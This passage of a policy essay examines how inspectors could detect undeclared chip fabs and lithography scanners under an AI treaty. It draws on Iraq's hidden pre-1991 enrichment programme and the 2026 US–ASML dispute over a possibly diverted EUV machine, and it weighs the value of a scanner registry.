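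### Iraq before 1991

Iraq is the standard warning against checking only what a state declares. It belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly checked the declared reactor fuel at its Tuwaitha nuclear centre, near Baghdad, and found it accounted for.

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider access. They found that Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium since the early 1980s. Iraq had done some of the work at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that earlier inspectors did not visit, and had put larger plants elsewhere. American aircraft had bombed one of these, at Tarmiya, without knowing it was an enrichment plant. A defector helped inspectors understand what to look for. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors photographed lorries carrying enrichment equipment away.

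The equipment was also a surprise, because few outsiders expected anyone to go back to calutrons. Iraq had relied mainly on these large electromagnetic machines, which the United States used in the Second World War and then abandoned as inefficient. Chipmakers also consider electron-beam writing inefficient, which is a reason to keep some watch on it. Although Iraq hid its program well, it had produced very little enriched uranium after about nine years and billions of dollars.

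A chip fab offers the same kind of cover as Tuwaitha. SemiAnalysis describes two SMIC fabs joined by a bridge, with an overhead track that can carry wafers between them. One fab is under American sanctions and works on advanced chips, while the other is allowed to import equipment because it officially runs only older processes. SemiAnalysis suspects that the two share work, though the bridge alone doesn't prove it. An inspector who verified every declared scanner in one building, but saw nothing else, could still misjudge what the site makes.

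### Finding an undeclared plant

Satellite images would make it easy to spot a large new fab but hard to spot a small line in an old one. The two hidden scanners would support about 1,000 wafers a month, while a large fab handles tens of thousands. A rough guess is that such a line would draw 5 to 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellite images reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment, and that smaller ones look like ordinary buildings. They also list fabs among the industrial sites whose steady power use makes a data centre hard to pick out. A hidden fab could be hard to pick out among those sites for the same reason.

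Procurement data should work better, since the line has to buy supplies every month. Baker proposes monitoring declared fabs' purchases to see whether they buy more material than their reported output requires. The same records could also reveal resist or spare parts being diverted from a declared fab. They would not help if the whole supply was secret and domestic.

Inspectors could follow up a lead with a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a site the state has not declared. Scher and colleagues call these visits critical to their draft treaty. For AI research, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests international search warrants, possibly approved by a judge whom the host country has accepted in advance. A scanner is a good target because engineers can't dismantle one in a day and would leave behind its foundations and pipework, but they could remove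 a small electron-beam tool within hours.

States may hesitate to use this power, though, because accusing a rival can strain relations, and finding nothing would embarrass the accuser. The Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed challenge inspections since 1997, and no member is known to have requested one.

Human sources have the best record so far of exposing secret lithography projects. OODA Loop's *How China built its ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival the West in* reproduces part of the Reuters report on the Shenzhen EUV prototype. Reuters relied on two people who knew the project. The team finished the machine, which fills nearly a whole factory floor, in early 2025. Although its engineers worked under false names, according to Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025), the public knew about the project by December.

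That result gives some support to Scher and Thiergart's view that international rules and whistleblower programmes may be enough to detect a secret chip supply chain. But the leak came after the prototype was producing light, and any secret projects that never leaked are missing from the record. A plant with a few hundred workers would also have fewer potential whistleblowers than a national EUV programme.

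A halt in publishing can also be a sign of a secret program. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. A treaty body could similarly watch for lithography specialists who stop publishing, filing patents or attending conferences.

### Estimating the odds

The chance of catching a hidden plant depends on how the layers combine. Suppose, purely for illustration, that in any year satellites have a 10 per cent chance of exposing it, procurement data 15, challenge inspections 20 and human sources 25. If the layers are independent:

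chance of surviving one year = 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 × 0.75 ≈ 46 per cent

Over three years of construction, the chance of escaping detection falls to about 10 per cent. If every detection rate is halved, it is about 33 per cent. Both figures assume that the layers of detection work independently, which overstates the inspectors' chances. A challenge inspection usually needs a tip from one of the other layers, and a security service that silences witnesses can also edit purchase records.

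There seems to be no published estimate of how many chips an undeclared fab could make before anyone found it, but work from 2025 and 2026 addresses several related questions. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models secret nuclear programmes and calculates the expected number of undetected attempts in ten years. If that number is 0.4 and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 per cent. The risk rises steeply if better detectors arrive later than about the third year. In the model, AI quickly accelerates design work, but physical production sets hard limits. The same is probably true of chipmaking, since a better-designed lens still has to be polished.

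The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* proposes a deal between the United States and China and analyses covert AI projects. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the plan's estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips. The other 1.5 per cent of today's 20.2 million chips would be about 300,000, or two years' output from the two hidden scanners. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains.

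How quickly inspectors need to find a hidden plant may depend on how long a pause in AI development has lasted. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause during which both sides keep adding computing power. As that power grows, a secret project can catch up with the frozen frontier sooner, even though the gap in capability is the same. A plant that takes three years to find might be tolerable at the start of a pause but dangerous near the end.

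### The June 2026 dispute over an EUV machine

A recent dispute between Washington and ASML shows how hard it is to establish where a single machine is. *US tells ASML it is concerned China may have top chip tool*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML's leaders he was worried that an EUV scanner might have reached China. ASML replied that there were none in the country. The Commerce Department did not answer when Bloomberg asked whether it had any evidence, and neither side has published proof.

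ASML had unusually good records of its EUV machines. After a meeting with Lutnick in April, it reported in a circulated document that 314 were in operation and 26 had been decommissioned, with none in China. According to the document, ASML can automatically detect when a machine stops working normally or loses its connection, and customers can't move one without ASML's help. The company also told Reuters that its most advanced EUV machines weigh 180 tons, as IO+'s *ASML denies selling advanced chip machine to China* (2026) reports.

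These are good reasons to doubt that anyone smuggled a working machine, but they are weaker for the 26 decommissioned ones, which presumably no longer send ASML a signal. ASML told Reuters that it had never shipped China an EUV machine or any part specially designed for one. That doesn't rule out a middleman buying parts elsewhere, and the Shenzhen prototype reportedly contains some from older ASML machines. Lutnick's concern could therefore have started with a whole scanner, some salvaged modules or the prototype itself, and each would need a different response.

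A registry could have settled part of this. Inspectors could have visited all 314 working machines, read their tags, and asked to see what remained of the other 26. If all 340 were accounted for, and Zeiss's optics deliveries showed that ASML had made no more, a missing ASML machine would be very unlikely. But nobody could have searched China for it, because the accusation, at least in public, didn't include a location.

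Outsiders could not take even the first step with a domestic scanner. ASML could add 314 and 26 and compare the total with its own production, but outsiders have no production total for Aishengna. An accusation that it had built one more machine than it declared could therefore remain unresolved for years.

### Would hidden chips make the registry useless?

Sceptics have a good case that a registry could be worse than none. The state most able to build unregistered scanners also controls the companies that would report them. It could set two machines aside before the first inspection and run them in a corner of an existing fab, and as its suppliers improved, it would need fewer foreign inputs to keep them going. Inspectors would still confirm every year that the listed scanners were in place, and other governments might hold back their own AI programmes because of those reports. Without a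 registry, those governments would at least know that they had no reliable count of the state's scanners.

A state that secretly made advanced chips would still need a data centre to run them. An A100 does about a third of the arithmetic of its successor, the H100, so 150,000 processors of that class equal about 50,000 H100s. By Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, a data centre with that much computing power draws about 50 megawatts, and more if it uses older chips. Satellites can usually detect much smaller data centres. They caution that a state actively hiding a site of this size might still succeed, but it would have to hide both the chip plant and the data centre, which is the larger building.

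A state that wanted hidden chips could also get them more easily by smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. Even the low figure equals almost six years of output from the two hidden scanners. As long as smuggling on that scale is possible, few governments would build a secret fab instead. If the treaty stopped the smuggling, a secret fab would become more attractive, and the registry would matter more.

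The registry also makes any unlisted scanner a violation, whatever it prints. Without it, a state could add scanners openly and claim they were for phone or car chips. A hidden production line would need its own resist, resist-processing tracks, spare parts and staff, because anything it borrowed from a declared fab could show up in that fab's accounts. Transformer reports that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that Huawei's capacity shortage would last at least three years and was "basically unsolvable" for now. A secret plant would compete with Huawei for the same scarce tools and engineers.

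On present evidence, the answer is stronger than the objection for the next few years, while Chinese fabs still depend on Japanese tracks and resist. The answer gets weaker with each input that China learns to make. A treaty body should therefore ask Tokyo Electron and the Japanese resist makers for their Chinese sales and service files at the outset, even if it doesn't yet have inspectors ready to use them.
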